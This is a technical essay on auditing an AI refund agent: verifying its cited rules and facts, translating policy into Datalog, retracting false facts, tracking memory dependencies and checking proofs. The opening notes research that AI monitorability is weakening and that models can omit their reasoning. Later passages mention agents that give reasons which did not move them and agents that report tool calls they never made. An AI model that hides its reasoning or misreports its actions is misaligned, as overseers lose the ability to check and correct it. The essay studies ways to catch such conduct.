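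Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. One possible cause, given in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), is that models that predict text better can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. An agent built on such a model can therefore leave more of its reasoning out of its rationale.

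### Checking a stated reason

A stated reason can be useful even if it isn't what moved the model. Suppose the shop requires the agent to name a rule and its facts with every proposal:

```
proposal   refund o17
rule       r1
facts      delivered(o17), damage_report(o17)
```

Software can then check whether the rule is in force, whether the facts are in the database, and whether the conclusion follows from the rule and the facts. For this proposal, that takes one rule application.

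These checks catch several kinds of bad reason. If the agent cites the threat of a bad review, no rule matches. If it cites an approval that Bo never gave, the fact is missing. If it cites Bo's approval and Ann's role as manager but leaves out Ann's delegation to Bo, the facts are real but aren't enough to derive the conclusion.

A reason that passes is a sufficient ground for the refund, and the agent put it forward itself. That may be enough for a reviewer who wants to know whether the shop should have paid, but not for one who suspects that the agent favours customers who make threats, because the agent could cite a valid ground for every refund.

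### Rules that the model writes and an engine runs

In 2023, two systems had language models write programs instead of explanations. Faithful Chain-of-Thought, by Lyu and colleagues, translates a question into Python, Datalog or a planning language, and a deterministic solver runs the result. Logic-LM translates problems into logic programs and other solver inputs, and revises those inputs when the solver returns an error message.

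The solver derives its answer from the program, so the program is a faithful explanation of the answer, but not of why the model wrote that program. Young notes that the approach doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning that nobody can put into symbols. Judging whether an email reports damage probably requires this kind of reasoning.

The Datalog tool that Pinheiro built for agents can keep the model's rules from one question to the next. To find who may approve refunds, an agent might write two rules that define authority. It then needs only one new rule, which uses those two, to find which approvals are valid. The engine also updates the derived facts whenever someone adds or removes a delegation.

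Pinheiro tested this with series of related questions about a university, a social network and a family tree. Agents using Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 reused an earlier relation in 179 of the 180 cases where one applied, and in 64 of 66 when the data changed between questions. All their answers in these series were correct.

On separate questions, Haiku answered 65 or 66 of 69 correctly in Datalog, depending on whether it also had to write the general rules of the database. In SQL, SPARQL and Python it answered 66 to 69 correctly. With thinking turned off, the scores were 60 to 62 in Datalog and 55 to 69 in the other languages. No difference between Datalog and another language was statistically significant, so Datalog's rarity does not seem to be a great obstacle. But each question had one correct answer, and the prompt stated the database's rules in plain English, whereas a shop's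 refund policy may be much less clear.

The tool accepts only positive Datalog, which has no negation, so an agent can't write the condition `not flagged(C)` in the payment rule. The shop could store a fact `cleared(C)` for every unflagged customer, but someone would have to delete that fact as soon as the fraud desk flags the customer.

Reuse also spreads mistakes. Suppose the agent swaps the two names in the delegation rule:

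```
authority(P)  :- delegates(P,Q), authority(Q).
```

Under this version, anyone can gain authority by delegating to Ann. The engine will apply it without an error, and every later question about authority will depend on it. The mistake doesn't show in the answers on the current database, because Ann and Bo have delegated to each other and both versions therefore give authority only to them.

The proofs do show the swap. With the correct rule, Bo's authority depends on Ann's delegation to Bo (f5), but with the swapped rule it depends on Bo's delegation to Ann (f6), so a reader can notice that the delegation goes the wrong way. Pinheiro's tool returns only answers and counts of changes, so the shop would have to produce the proof with another engine.

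### Translating a written policy into rules

A model can also translate the shop's whole policy into Datalog before the agent starts work. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* notes that the model may omit a clause, add a rule that the text doesn't support, or misrepresent a condition. FORGE's developers therefore check that each relevant requirement in the text has at least one rule (coverage) and that the text justifies each rule (faithfulness).

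Suppose the written policy says that the shop refunds goods that arrive damaged, and that managers and their delegates can approve other refunds. A translation without r4 fails the coverage check because nothing represents the delegates. A translation that adds refunds for loyal customers fails the faithfulness check. This version of r1 is harder to catch:

```
refund_ok(O)  :- delivered(O).
```

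It passes the coverage check because the sentence about damaged goods now has a rule. It fails the faithfulness check only if the checker compares every condition with the text. FORGE's developers also suggest analysing when the rules would allow a sensitive action. Here, this analysis would show that every delivered order qualifies for a refund.

A failed check can also mean that the English is ambiguous. For instance, it is unclear whether an undamaged lamp in a dented box counts as damaged goods under the policy. The shop has to decide this before anyone can translate the sentence correctly.

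Some errors are easy for software to find. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), a paper on a tool for translating access policies, notes that language models may invent entities and attributes. Pinheiro's tool compares each program with the database's predicates, so it could reject a rule that uses a made-up predicate, `loyal_customer`. Other errors leave a valid program. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists added or missing negations, reversed implications, omissions and fabrications. If a translator dropped the `not` from the shop's fraud check, the shop would pay only flagged customers.

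Checking coverage and faithfulness requires comparing meanings, so a person or another model has to do it. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tested how well a model does this. The researchers inserted 650 errors into translated access policies, such as a wrong actor or a permission turned into a prohibition, then asked a language model whether the original sentence stated each rule. The model found 94.6% of the errors.

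But with the most common real error, the model had no rule to compare, because the translation had recorded a permission or duty only as a statement that one thing belongs to another. A simple automatic check for this pattern flagged 11 sentences, 10 of which were wrong. Checking existing rules can miss omissions, so coverage needs a separate check.

These figures measure how many errors a checker finds rather than how many a translator makes. The nearest measurements of translation errors come from other formal languages. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models produced valid syntax for 96.1% of the planning problems in one benchmark. But GPT-4o, a model from 2024, expressed the intended problem only 24.8% of the time, and the best specially trained model did so 34.2% of the time.

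*Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested an agent that translates mathematical statements into the language of Lean, a proof checker. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations, but only 57.7% also had the right meaning. Feedback from Lean helped the agent more than any other tool, but nearly half of the additional translations that Lean accepted because of this feedback had the wrong meaning. Logic-LM's revisions face the same problem, because a solver gives no error message when a program runs but answers the wrong question.

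Newer models do better. GPT-5.2 graded the translations, and for two models released after it, a review attributed only 4 of 54 rejections to translation errors. The low rates for older models are therefore a poor guide to what the shop should expect today.

The closest test to applying a refund policy uses commercial contracts. Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, had a model translate four contracts into executable rules once, then applied those rules to 400 simulated events, such as shipments to be priced. Lawyers and other experts interpreted the contracts separately to establish the correct results. The system got 99.5% of the events right, whereas models that reread the contract for each event got 58% to 83%. Both of the system's errors came from the small model that operated the rules, which chose the wrong clause in one case and supplied incomplete facts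 in the other.

This suggests that a careful translation can be very accurate. But Sójka and Kowalczyk work for the company that sells the system, and they drew the test scenarios from live use of the same four contracts. The company may already have corrected mistakes in those translations, so the result doesn't show how many errors a first attempt would contain.

### A late parcel recorded as damage

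Even a perfect translation doesn't protect against a false fact. Suppose the customer who placed order o19 writes:

```
h1  Order o19 came nine days late.
h2  The lamp was for a birthday, and the party is over.
h3  Please refund me.
```

The model enters `damage_report(o19)`, proposes a refund and cites r1. Nothing in the email says that the lamp is damaged. Even so, most of the checks pass:

| Check | Result |
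|---|---|
| Is r1 in force? | pass |
| Are `delivered(o19)` and `damage_report(o19)` in the database? | pass |
| Does r1 derive `refund_ok(o19)` from them? | pass |
| Does r1 match the written policy? | pass |
| Did the model have the email when it entered the report? | pass |
| Does the email say that the goods were damaged? | fail |

The second check did not catch the error because this agent enters its own damage reports. It would have caught the error if the model had cited a damage report without entering one.

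*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) describes the same limit in drug manufacturing. Software can verify that a model classified a fault as minor, major or critical, but not that the classification is correct. For o19, the software can verify that the report has the right form and refers to a real order.

The last check needs a reader, either a person or a second model. The shop can turn the stored fact back into English, "the customer reports that o19 arrived damaged", and ask the reader whether the email says so. It could also make the agent quote the sentence it relied on. Software can then confirm that the quotation appears in the email, and the reader has to judge only that sentence. The shop can also find the sentence by rerunning the model on parts of the email.

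The translator may have contributed to this error by leaving out a clause in the written policy that grants refunds for late deliveries. If so, the customer was owed the money, and the agent may have applied r1 too broadly because no rule fitted the case. A coverage check would find the missing rule, and the shop could correct the reason for the refund without reversing the payment.

### Executed, tested or only stated

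A record of a refund may contain rule applications, results of reruns and the model's own claims. If they all look alike, a reviewer may trust the claims as much as the rule applications. The record should therefore show how each link was established.

*VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that analyse data. The system automatically traces which values in the agent's code depend on which others. The agent itself adds two more kinds of link, one from a computed value to a description of it, and one from earlier claims to a new conclusion. The system checks that each description refers to an existing value, but not that the description is true. A misleading description still appears as a separate link that a reviewer can inspect.

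For the refund agent, three labels would be enough. An executed link comes from software that performed the step. A tested link has support from reruns or from cases with known answers. A stated link has only the model's word behind it. The record for o17 could then look like this:

| Result | Depends on | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| payment | `pay(o17)` | executed | the policy engine allowed the call |
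| `pay(o17)` | `refund_ok(o17)`, f7, no flag on Dee | executed | r5 |
| `refund_ok(o17)` | f1, f2 | executed | r1 |
| f2 | e2, "The lamp's glass shade is cracked" | tested | the model reports damage from e2 alone |
| proposal to pay | f2 | stated | "The lamp arrived broken, so r1 applies" |
| r1 | the written policy | stated | a model's translation |

The software that performed the step or ran the test should assign the label, because otherwise the agent could label its own claims as tested. Labels can also change. If the shop runs r1 on cases its staff have already decided, the last link becomes tested for every refund that used r1. Rerunning the payment step could do the same for the proposal.

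If the shop stores the links as facts, two rules find everything that depends on an untested claim:

```
unverified(X)  :- link(X,Y,stated).
unverified(X)  :- link(X,Y,L), unverified(Y).
```

The payment itself will be on that list if the record also links it to the proposal.

The labels show how a link was established, not whether it is a good reason. In the late parcel example, h1 is a sentence about a lamp that came nine days late. If the model reports damage from h1 alone, the link from `damage_report(o19)` to h1 is still correctly labelled "tested". The reviewer can find the mistake only by reading the report alongside h1 and seeing that h1 is about lateness, not damage.

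## When a recorded fact turns out to be false

Suppose an employee rereads the email about order o17 and finds that the model misread it. The box was dented, but the lamp was fine. The shop withdraws f2, the damage report, and wants to know what else has to change.

The policy engine logged this derivation before it let the payment through:

```
refund_ok(o17)    by r1 from f1, f2
```

One of its two premises is now gone, so the grounds the engine used no longer justify the refund. The rules still permit the refund by r2, through Bo's approval (f3, f4 and f5).

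### Justified then, justifiable now

The payment was justified at the time because, at 09:04, the database contained f1 and f2, r1 was in force, and the permission followed from them. Withdrawing f2 a week later doesn't change that. The reviewer needs to know this to locate the error. The engine applied a correct rule to the facts it had, so she should investigate how the model reads emails.

What happens to the money depends on whether the corrected facts justify the payment. For o17, the shop can leave the payment alone and add to the record that Bo's approval supports it. Without that approval, the shop would have to decide whether to ask for the money back, even though the engine had worked as intended.

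The corrected facts must still describe how things stood at 09:04. If Ann leaves the shop in April, f4 stops being true, but a refund made in March on her authority is still justified. If the shop discovers that Ann was never a manager and somebody entered f4 by mistake, the same refund is no longer justified. Deleting f4 would treat the two cases alike. The database therefore needs to store the period during which a fact held, separately from when somebody recorded or withdrew it.

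With that information, the reviewer can sort the payments:

| Logged grounds | Other grounds | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| still true | not needed | nothing |
| false | held at the time of payment | keeps the payment, records the other ground, looks for the source of the false fact |
| false | arose only later | treats the payment as unauthorized when made and approved afterwards |
| false | none | decides whether to recover the money |

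### Finding what depended on the fact

If the shop has stored its proofs, the `rests_on` rules shown earlier find every decision whose proof used a withdrawn fact. They cover only recorded proofs, so if the shop withdraws f4 instead of f2, the results won't include o17. But `refund_ok(o17)` has still lost one of its two grounds, and a database that keeps its conclusions up to date must account for that.

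Actions need different treatment from conclusions. The shop can delete `refund_ok(o17)`, but it can't change the fact that it paid. Suppose Dee asked for another refund of €40 later in March, and the engine refused because Dee's total for the month, including the €60 for o17, was already €470 and the limit was €500. The refusal depends on the payment for o17, but not on whether that payment was justified, so it remains correct after the shop withdraws f2. It would stop being justified only if the shop got the €60 back. A search should therefore stop when it reaches an action and let a person decide whether to reverse it.

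The error can also be a missing fact. Suppose the fraud desk flagged Dee before the payment, but the flag never reached the database. The correction adds the flag, which no stored proof contains, so the reviewer has to search for proofs that relied on the flag's absence. She can do this only if the engine recorded its failed lookups.

### Truth maintenance

The truth maintenance system that Doyle published in 1979 is an early AI system for this kind of correction. It records the inferences that another program draws, storing each as a justification that links a conclusion to its premises. It labels a statement "in" if there is currently a good reason to believe it and "out" if there isn't. "Out" does not mean false, so if f2 goes out, the database no longer contains the statement that the customer reported damage, but it doesn't contain the statement that the customer reported none either.

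The lecture notes *Truth-Maintenance Procedure* describe how the system updates the labels. It lists the changed statement and everything that follows from it, then looks for a well-founded justification for each, meaning one that leads back to accepted premises without relying on the statement itself. If it finds none, it labels the statement "out".

For o17, f2 goes out and the justification by r1 fails. The justification by r2 is well-founded, so `refund_ok(o17)` stays in, with r2 as its current support. This is enough for a reasoning program, but the labels no longer show that r1 was the support when the shop paid, so an auditor can't use them in place of a log.

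A system of this kind holds one set of beliefs at a time and must relabel its statements to consider another. To avoid this, de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, labels each statement with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. If the six base facts are the assumptions, the labels are:

```
authority(ann)     {f4}
authority(bo)      {f4, f5}
refund_ok(o17)     {f1, f2}, {f3, f4, f5}
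```

*The Computational Complexity of Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems* (Provan, 1988) describes a label as a set of minimal supports. For the refund, these supports are the minimal witnesses. A label differs from the set of minimal witnesses when assumptions conflict, because it leaves out any set of assumptions that the system has found to be contradictory.

Withdrawing f2 now requires no relabelling. The reviewer only has to check whether `refund_ok(o17)` has a set without f2, and it has {f3, f4, f5}. The delegation loop doesn't change the label of `authority(ann)`. It could only add the set {f4, f5, f6}, which the system drops because it contains {f4}. The drawback is that labels can grow very large. In the earlier example of delegation through 20 stages, the last person's label would contain more than a million sets.

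De Kleer developed the method partly for troubleshooting electronic circuits. Each assumption there is that a given component works, and a contradiction with a measurement shows that at least one component in a particular set is faulty, but not which one. Similarly, if the email reports a cracked lamp and a photograph shows an intact one, truth maintenance can establish that the two conflict, but somebody has to choose which to withdraw. The theory of belief revision studies that choice. Almeida and Casals (2026) point out in *From Doyle to AGM* that the theory's dominant framework needs a ranking of which beliefs to keep but offers little guidance on how to obtain one.

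### Deleting and rederiving

Databases face the same problem when they store derived facts instead of computing them afresh for each query. The standard method for recursive rules is delete-and-rederive, which Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian published in 1993. It works in two steps:

1. Delete the withdrawn fact and every conclusion that some rule application derives from a deleted fact. Repeat until there is nothing more to delete.
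2. Restore each deleted conclusion that a rule can derive from the facts that remain. Repeat until there is nothing more to restore.

The table shows four separate withdrawals from the original refund program. "All three" means `authority(ann)`, `authority(bo)` and `refund_ok(o17)`.

| Withdrawn | Conclusions deleted | Conclusions restored |
|---|---|---|
| f2 | refund_ok(o17) | refund_ok(o17), by r2 |
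| f4 | all three | refund_ok(o17), by r1 |
| f2 and f4 | all three | none |
| f6 | all three | all three |

The row for f4 shows why the method deletes so much at first. Without f4, the two delegations can't give Ann or Bo any authority. An engine might try to save work by counting the rule applications behind each conclusion and deleting a conclusion only when its count reaches zero. The count for `authority(ann)` starts at two, one for r3 and one for r4. Withdrawing f4 reduces it to one. The remaining application uses `authority(bo)`, whose only application uses `authority(ann)`, so both conclusions would survive, each supported only by the other. Delete-and-rederive removes both, then looks for other ways to derive them and finds none.

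As the row for f6 shows, the engine deletes three conclusions and then derives all of them again, even though Bo's delegation to Ann was redundant. The backward/forward algorithm, which Motik and colleagues published in 2015, reduces this unnecessary work by looking for another proof of a conclusion before deleting it.

After f2 is withdrawn, the engine has the same three conclusions as before, and the database has no record that one of them was briefly gone. The shop should therefore run this method only on its current database and leave the log of past decisions unchanged.

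### Agent memories that record their reasons

An agent that works over many sessions keeps notes, some of which are conclusions. The refund agent might note that Bo is allowed to approve refunds and rely on that for months. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that research concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it, giving it up or recovering from errors.

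*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how an assistant can act on an outdated result. The assistant verifies a software library and stores the passing result. The library uses a model signed with a particular key. Twenty-two sessions later, the user says that the key has been revoked but doesn't mention the library. All the assistant's notes were true when it wrote them, but when the user then asks it to publish the library, it finds the old result in memory and publishes.

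The Tether system adds a field to each stored result that lists what the result depends on. Before the agent reads a result, software follows these links through the whole memory. If anything along the way has failed or has a newer version, the stored result doesn't change, but the agent sees it as unsettled and has to check again.

In simulated histories, an agent using Tether published 0.3% (4 of 1,364) of the objects that had become unsafe because something they depended on had failed. An agent with the same memory but no links published 62%. The Tether agent also made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything each time. Treating every stored result as unsettled after any failure was just as safe but took 32% more checks than Tether.

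The language model that writes the memory also supplies the links, using relations that the user's messages state outright. It found 99.8% of the links when each relation arrived together with the result it supported. In a variant where relations could arrive in a different session, it found 84% of the links if the relation came before the result and 66% if it came after. The share of unsafe objects that the agent published rose to 9.4% in the first case and 22.1% in the second. The agent published 1 of 370 unsafe objects when all the links behind the object were in place, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing.

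*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies dependency tracking to conversations. A language model classifies each utterance as one or more of eight operations, such as an observation, a hypothesis or a revision. Ordinary software then updates a map of which claims depend on which. In one scenario, a team chooses a document-editing system based on several assumptions, including that documents will stay short. If any of these assumptions fails, the software should flag that choice but leave the team's decision about access rights alone.

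Some tests take the links from updates that the benchmark provides in structured form, while in others GPT-4o extracts the updates from the text. The most direct test of retraction used known links. Following them all the way found exactly the affected conclusions in all 64 scenarios, while following them for one step did so in only 13. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it was given only the relevant chain, and 61 when it was given the full record of about 51,000 tokens. Software is better here mainly because it gives the same answer every time and takes less than a microsecond, even after 2,000 turns.

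A retraction should also leave the old record readable. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each memory one of four labels: active, needs verification, historical only, or superseded. When new evidence replaces a record, the record becomes superseded, a claim it supported needs verification, and a decision based on that claim becomes historical only. PACMI keeps the original text in every case. One comparison system, in which a model rewrote outdated memories in place, answered 42% of questions about the past correctly, compared with 100% for PACMI. A shop that overwrote f2 would be unable to explain the payment at 09:04. It should instead add an entry recording who withdrew f2, when and why.

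PACMI made 3 errors on 300 questions, compared with 29 for the best alternative, but this is weak evidence that dependency tracking helps. The links came from the benchmark's own annotations, and every case had the same chain of two links. Without the step that follows the links, PACMI made 11 errors, an increase that could be due to chance. A separate step, which checks questions for outdated assumptions, mattered much more.

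PACMI's benchmark also contains no record that should survive because it has a second ground, as the permission for o17 does. Tether's links can't express a second ground either, because they mean that a result needs everything on its list. That rule suits a library and its parts, but if a memory linked `refund_ok(o17)` to all five facts from both proofs, withdrawing f2 would make the permission unsettled. This amounts to the deletion step of delete-and-rederive, with a new check by the agent replacing rederivation. The map that He and colleagues use can hold separate arguments for the same claim, so the argument from Bo's approval could survive if somebody had recorded it.

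### Noticing a change and repairing the conclusion

A Datalog engine can repair a conclusion exactly by applying the rules again. If a language model drew the conclusion, the model may get the new conclusion wrong. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the two steps separately. In its example, an assistant stores a list of the user's important contacts, which it worked out from calendar records and the user's definition of "important".

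In one test, the user changes definitions that stored values depend on. A memory system that never detected the change gave correct values for 7.5% of the affected items. Another detected nearly every change and had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, recompute the values, but only 6.7% were right. When exact computation replaced the model, all the recomputed values were right. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, got 91.8% right when it received every relevant record, compared with 97.3% for exact computation.

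Xu and colleagues also tried building the dependency links from the records that the model had cited. These links missed 16.9% of the changed items after ordinary revisions to the records and 32.4% after a change of definition. Most of the misses involved records that the model couldn't have cited because they didn't exist yet, such as a later meeting that turned someone into an important contact. The list of refunds behind Dee's monthly total has the same weakness, unless the log also contains the query that produced it.

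### Scoring a justification against a known one

Measuring how good a recorded justification is requires knowing the right answer. The benchmark in *MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents each event both as a plain English sentence and in symbolic form. The memory system under test reads only the sentences. A Datalog program with negation and totals computes the correct answers from the symbolic versions.

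One example is a count of Vera's business trips abroad in 2026. Vera works in Ashfell, a city in Corvia, and has three trips booked, all outside Corvia. In July, a message arrives with the news that a hotel booking for one trip has moved to Corby, which is also in Corvia. The count falls from three to two, although the message includes neither Vera's country nor the number of trips.

For every question, the benchmark stores a derivation graph with the answer at the root, intermediate conclusions below it and events at the leaves. It also stores the minimal witnesses, which here are minimal sets of events that yield the answer. Vera's question has one minimal witness, which contains nine of the eleven events and omits the cancelled booking and a remark that Vera is abroad more than at the office. One of the nine events is a statement that the list of trips is complete. Before that event, the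 correct answer is "unknown", since there could be other trips.

The full benchmark has 4,692 events and 1,503 questions about travel expenses, shopping and university degrees. The people and places are fictional, so a model can't answer from general knowledge. Gao and colleagues tested four memory systems and two simpler methods that only search the original messages. GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning turned off, wrote all the answers.

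| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| results from the four memory systems | 30.4% to 48.3% |
| results of a keyword search (BM25) | 58.3% |
| the whole history | 79.8% |
| only the events that support the answer | 96.0% |

The model could therefore answer nearly all the questions once it had the right evidence. In a separate comparison, turning on reasoning raised accuracy with the whole history from 80% to 93%.

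Gao and colleagues also used the derivation graphs to find where an answer went wrong. They asked each system about the intermediate conclusions, working from the answer down towards the events, until they reached a wrong conclusion whose inputs were right. In 61% to 85% of the memory systems' wrong answers, at least one such error concerned something the system could state when asked directly but had not retrieved for the original question. Two of the memory systems, Mem0 and LightMem, supplied a rule only 17% and 8% of the time when asked for it directly. A refund agent with such a memory might remember Bo's approval but not the rule that makes it count.

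To test how well memory systems keep up with changes, Gao and colleagues asked 132 questions again at five points in each history. When the answer had not changed, the systems stayed correct 91% to 93% of the time. When a new event stated the new answer, they updated correctly in 82.4% of cases, though this rate comes from only 18 changes. When the change followed only indirectly, as with Vera's hotel, the rate was 41.1%, based on 88 changes. Gao and colleagues recommend storing what each conclusion depends on, as databases do when they maintain derived facts.

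The benchmark scores citations as well as answers. Let E be the events that a system cites, S all events that contribute to some derivation of the answer, and W a minimal witness. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap S|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \max_{W} \frac{|E \cap W|}{|W|}$$

Precision falls if the system cites irrelevant events. Recall measures how much of the best-matching witness it cites. A correct answer counts as properly supported if both are at least 0.5.

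The same formulas can score a justification for the refund of o17, with facts in place of events:

| Cited | Precision | Recall | Enough to permit the refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1, f2 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| f3, f4, f5 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| f3, f4 | 1 | 0.67 | no |
| f1, f3 | 1 | 0.5 | no |
| f2 and the threat of a bad review | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |

All five would pass. Gao and colleagues chose a lenient threshold because they did not want to require complete citations. An audit should require a recall of 1, meaning the cited facts include a whole witness.

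The row for f3, f4 and f5 gets a full score even though the engine used r1, because the formula accepts any valid derivation. To check whether a justification matches what the engine did, the reviewer has to compare it with the logged set {f1, f2} alone. The justification citing f3, f4 and f5 has a recall of 0 against that set.

Every question in the benchmark also has a cutoff date, and the Datalog program can compute the correct answer and its witnesses for any date. For a cutoff at 09:04, a justification that cites f1 and f2 scores 1 on both measures. Once f2 is withdrawn, the only witness left is {f3, f4, f5}, and the same justification scores 0 on both, although the refund is still permitted.

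## What an audit record must store and how it is checked

To find out what the engine relied on, a reviewer needs a record that still makes sense after the data, the rules and the model have changed. For order o17, the record must include the engine's derivation, the search for a fraud flag and the model call that produced the damage report.

### The record for order o17

```
call c1     pay_refund(order o17, EUR 60, customer 5512)
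            9 March 2026, 09:04    paid, transaction 88213

facts       f1  delivered(o17)       version 1   carrier's record
            f2  damage_report(o17)   version 1   model call m1
            f7  placed_by(o17,dee)   version 1   order database

absences    a1  flagged(dee)         fraud desk's list, copy of 08:00,
                                     all customers, searched for 5512

rules       r1  version 3  refund_ok(O) :- delivered(O), damage_report(O).
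            r5  version 2  pay(O) :- refund_ok(O), placed_by(O,C),
                                     not flagged(C).

steps       s1  refund_ok(o17)   r1, O=o17          from f1, f2
            s2  pay(o17)         r5, O=o17, C=dee   from s1, f7, a1

model call  m1  model version, settings, hash of the full input
                output: damage_report(o17)

links       c1 allowed because of s2    executed
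            s1, s2                      executed
            f2 from the email's e2      tested (added 20 March)
            c1 proposed because of f2   stated
```

Mangle's exported proofs already include the rule texts, variable values, steps and leaves. The shop would have to add the times, versions, sources and description of the search. The variable values are optional, because a program can recover them by matching each rule to its premises, but they make the record easier to read.

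The shop can also store each version of a rule once and put only its hash in the record. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, often 32 bytes long, and in practice nobody can find two texts with the same code. The reviewer can use the hash to confirm that she has the right version of r1, but she can't recover a lost text from it. A hash of the model's input likewise lets her check the input but not recover it. To rerun the model on parts of the email, she needs the email, the instructions and everything else the model received, and the provider must still offer that version of the model.

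The record also exposes a gap in the policy. The call contains an amount, but `pay(o17)` doesn't, so the same proof would have permitted a refund of €600. The shop could fix this by deriving `pay(O,M)`, where M is the price on the order. In general, a proof justifies only the arguments of a tool call that appear in the proof's conclusion.

### Size compared with the full session

The record has roughly 1,000 characters. Eight hashes, written as 64 characters each, would bring it to about 1.5 kilobytes.

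Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, estimate the size of two fuller kinds of record for a hypothetical ten-step investigation. Checkpoints, which save the agent's whole state after every step, would take about 560 KB. Agent Execution Records, the format Vispute and Kadam propose, would take 25 to 130 KB.

Checkpoints are large mainly because each one repeats everything before it. If every step adds the same amount of data, ten checkpoints contain 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 of these amounts, and each amount is about 10 KB. Storing every message once would then take only ten of these amounts, or about 100 KB.

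At 10,000 refunds a month, the proof records would take up 15 megabytes, the sessions 1 gigabyte and the checkpoints 5.6 gigabytes. A shop can afford to store any of these, so it doesn't need to discard the sessions to save space. A separate proof record is still worth keeping because a reviewer can read it in a minute and a program can check it.

Full sessions can also be used for the "mock replay" that Vispute and Kadam describe, in which a model reasons through an old case again and receives the recorded tool results instead of live ones. The recordings would provide the simulated tools needed to rerun the refund decision. But if the model requests a lookup that it didn't make in the original run, the recording has no result to return.

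### Checking a proof in one pass

Someone who receives the record doesn't need to trust the engine that made it. Tantow, Gerlach and colleagues, in *Verifying Datalog Reasoning with Lean*, present a small program that checks Datalog proofs from other engines. In its most efficient format, a proof is a numbered list in which every premise comes before its conclusion:

```
0  delivered(o17)
1  damage_report(o17)
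2  refund_ok(o17)       from 0, 1
```

The checker goes through the list once. An entry without premises must be in the database. For entry 2, the checker looks for a rule that derives `refund_ok` from a delivery and a damage report. It finds r1 and matches the head to `refund_ok(o17)`, which sets O to o17. With that value, the body of r1 must be identical to entries 0 and 1, and it is. If entry 2 had listed only the delivery as a premise, no rule would have matched, and the checker would have reported entry 2 as faulty.

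Checking each entry takes one lookup or one match, so for a given policy the checking time is proportional to the length of the proof. A circular proof fails the check because each entry may refer only to earlier ones. A log of first derivations is already in this order.

Checking is much faster than deriving because the checker doesn't have to search for facts and rules that fit together. On a laptop, the Nemo engine took 59 seconds to find all the connections in a chain of 1,000 links. The checker then took 0.1 seconds to verify the proof that the two ends are connected. In a test with a medical ontology, proofs of 1,000 randomly chosen conclusions came to 4.4 MB and took 0.2 seconds to check. Proofs written out as trees can take far longer to check. One proof was 313 MB as a tree and took 16 seconds to check, but as a numbered list it was 12 KB and took less than 0.1 seconds.

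Tantow and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the checker accepts a proof exactly when every step follows from the rules. But the tested version did not receive a list of database facts and accepted every entry without premises as given, so an invented damage report would have passed. For an audit, the shop would have to give the checker the database facts as they stood at 09:04.

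The checker also covers only rules without negation, so it can verify step s1 but not s2. To check s2, the reviewer needs the fraud desk's list from 08:00 and has to confirm that Dee isn't on it.

That is enough because r5 negates a stored fact. The shop's first version of r5 negated the derived fact `fraud_hold(O)`, and a derived fact may be missing from a list only because somebody left it out. For a rule like that, the engine can supply its complete final set of facts. The reviewer's software checks that the set contains the whole database and that no rule derives anything new from it. If both checks pass, the set contains every derivable fact, so a hold that isn't in it can't be derived. Tantow and colleagues' checker includes a first, unoptimised version of the test for new conclusions. This test is slower than checking a proof because the software has to try every rule application instead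 of only the recorded ones.

### Errors that a valid proof can contain

Wang and Wu (2026), in *PAGR*, prove that everything a set of rules derives is true if the stored facts are true and the rules are valid. They stress that both conditions must be established outside the mathematics, because storing a statement doesn't make it correct.

Their system for retrieving knowledge marks each statement as base, derived or hypothesis. Anything a language model proposes is a hypothesis, whatever its confidence score. It can become a base fact only through new evidence, and a derived fact only through a valid derivation. If the shop adopted this scheme, f2 would remain a hypothesis until, for example, an employee had looked at a photograph of the lamp. Until then, the damage proof couldn't justify a payment, though the approval proof still could. Requiring such a check for small claims would defeat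 the purpose of an agent that handles them alone, but the shop might reasonably require it above a certain amount.

A checker can't find a payment that has no record, so the reviewer needs to compare the records with an independent list, such as the payment provider's monthly statement.

Vispute and Kadam do something similar for all of an agent's tool calls. One program sits between the agent and its tools and copies every request and reply, a second logs shell commands, and a third watches for changes to files. The agent can't alter these logs. After the session, another program compares them with the agent's own account and looks for unreported calls, invented calls and differences in the inputs. This comparison could catch an agent that reports a search in Montreal but searched in Ashburn. It doesn't test the agent's stated reasons.

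A payment made under a badly written rule also has a valid proof, but the shop can use the version numbers to find all such payments later.

### What existing formats can express

W3C PROV is a general standard for recording where things came from. It describes artifacts, the activities that used or generated them, and whoever was responsible. In PROV, the policy check for o17 would be an activity that used f1 and f2 and generated `refund_ok(o17)`. The shop could store r1 as another artifact the activity used.

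Wang and colleagues point out that PROV has no relation for "supports" or "contradicts", because these depend on comparing the contents of two artifacts. PROV can therefore record that a damage report came from an email, but the link would look the same if the email were only about a late delivery.

A PROV record that simply links `refund_ok(o17)` to f1 through f5 merges the two alternative grounds, as lineage does. The shop could represent each rule application as its own activity, but other people's software wouldn't treat these activities as steps in a proof.

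PROV-AGENT extends PROV with agents and their steps, mainly for scientific workflows. Vispute and Kadam describe it as a way to capture causal lineage, meaning which steps and data led to which results. A reviewer would still need the rules to decide whether those results were permitted.

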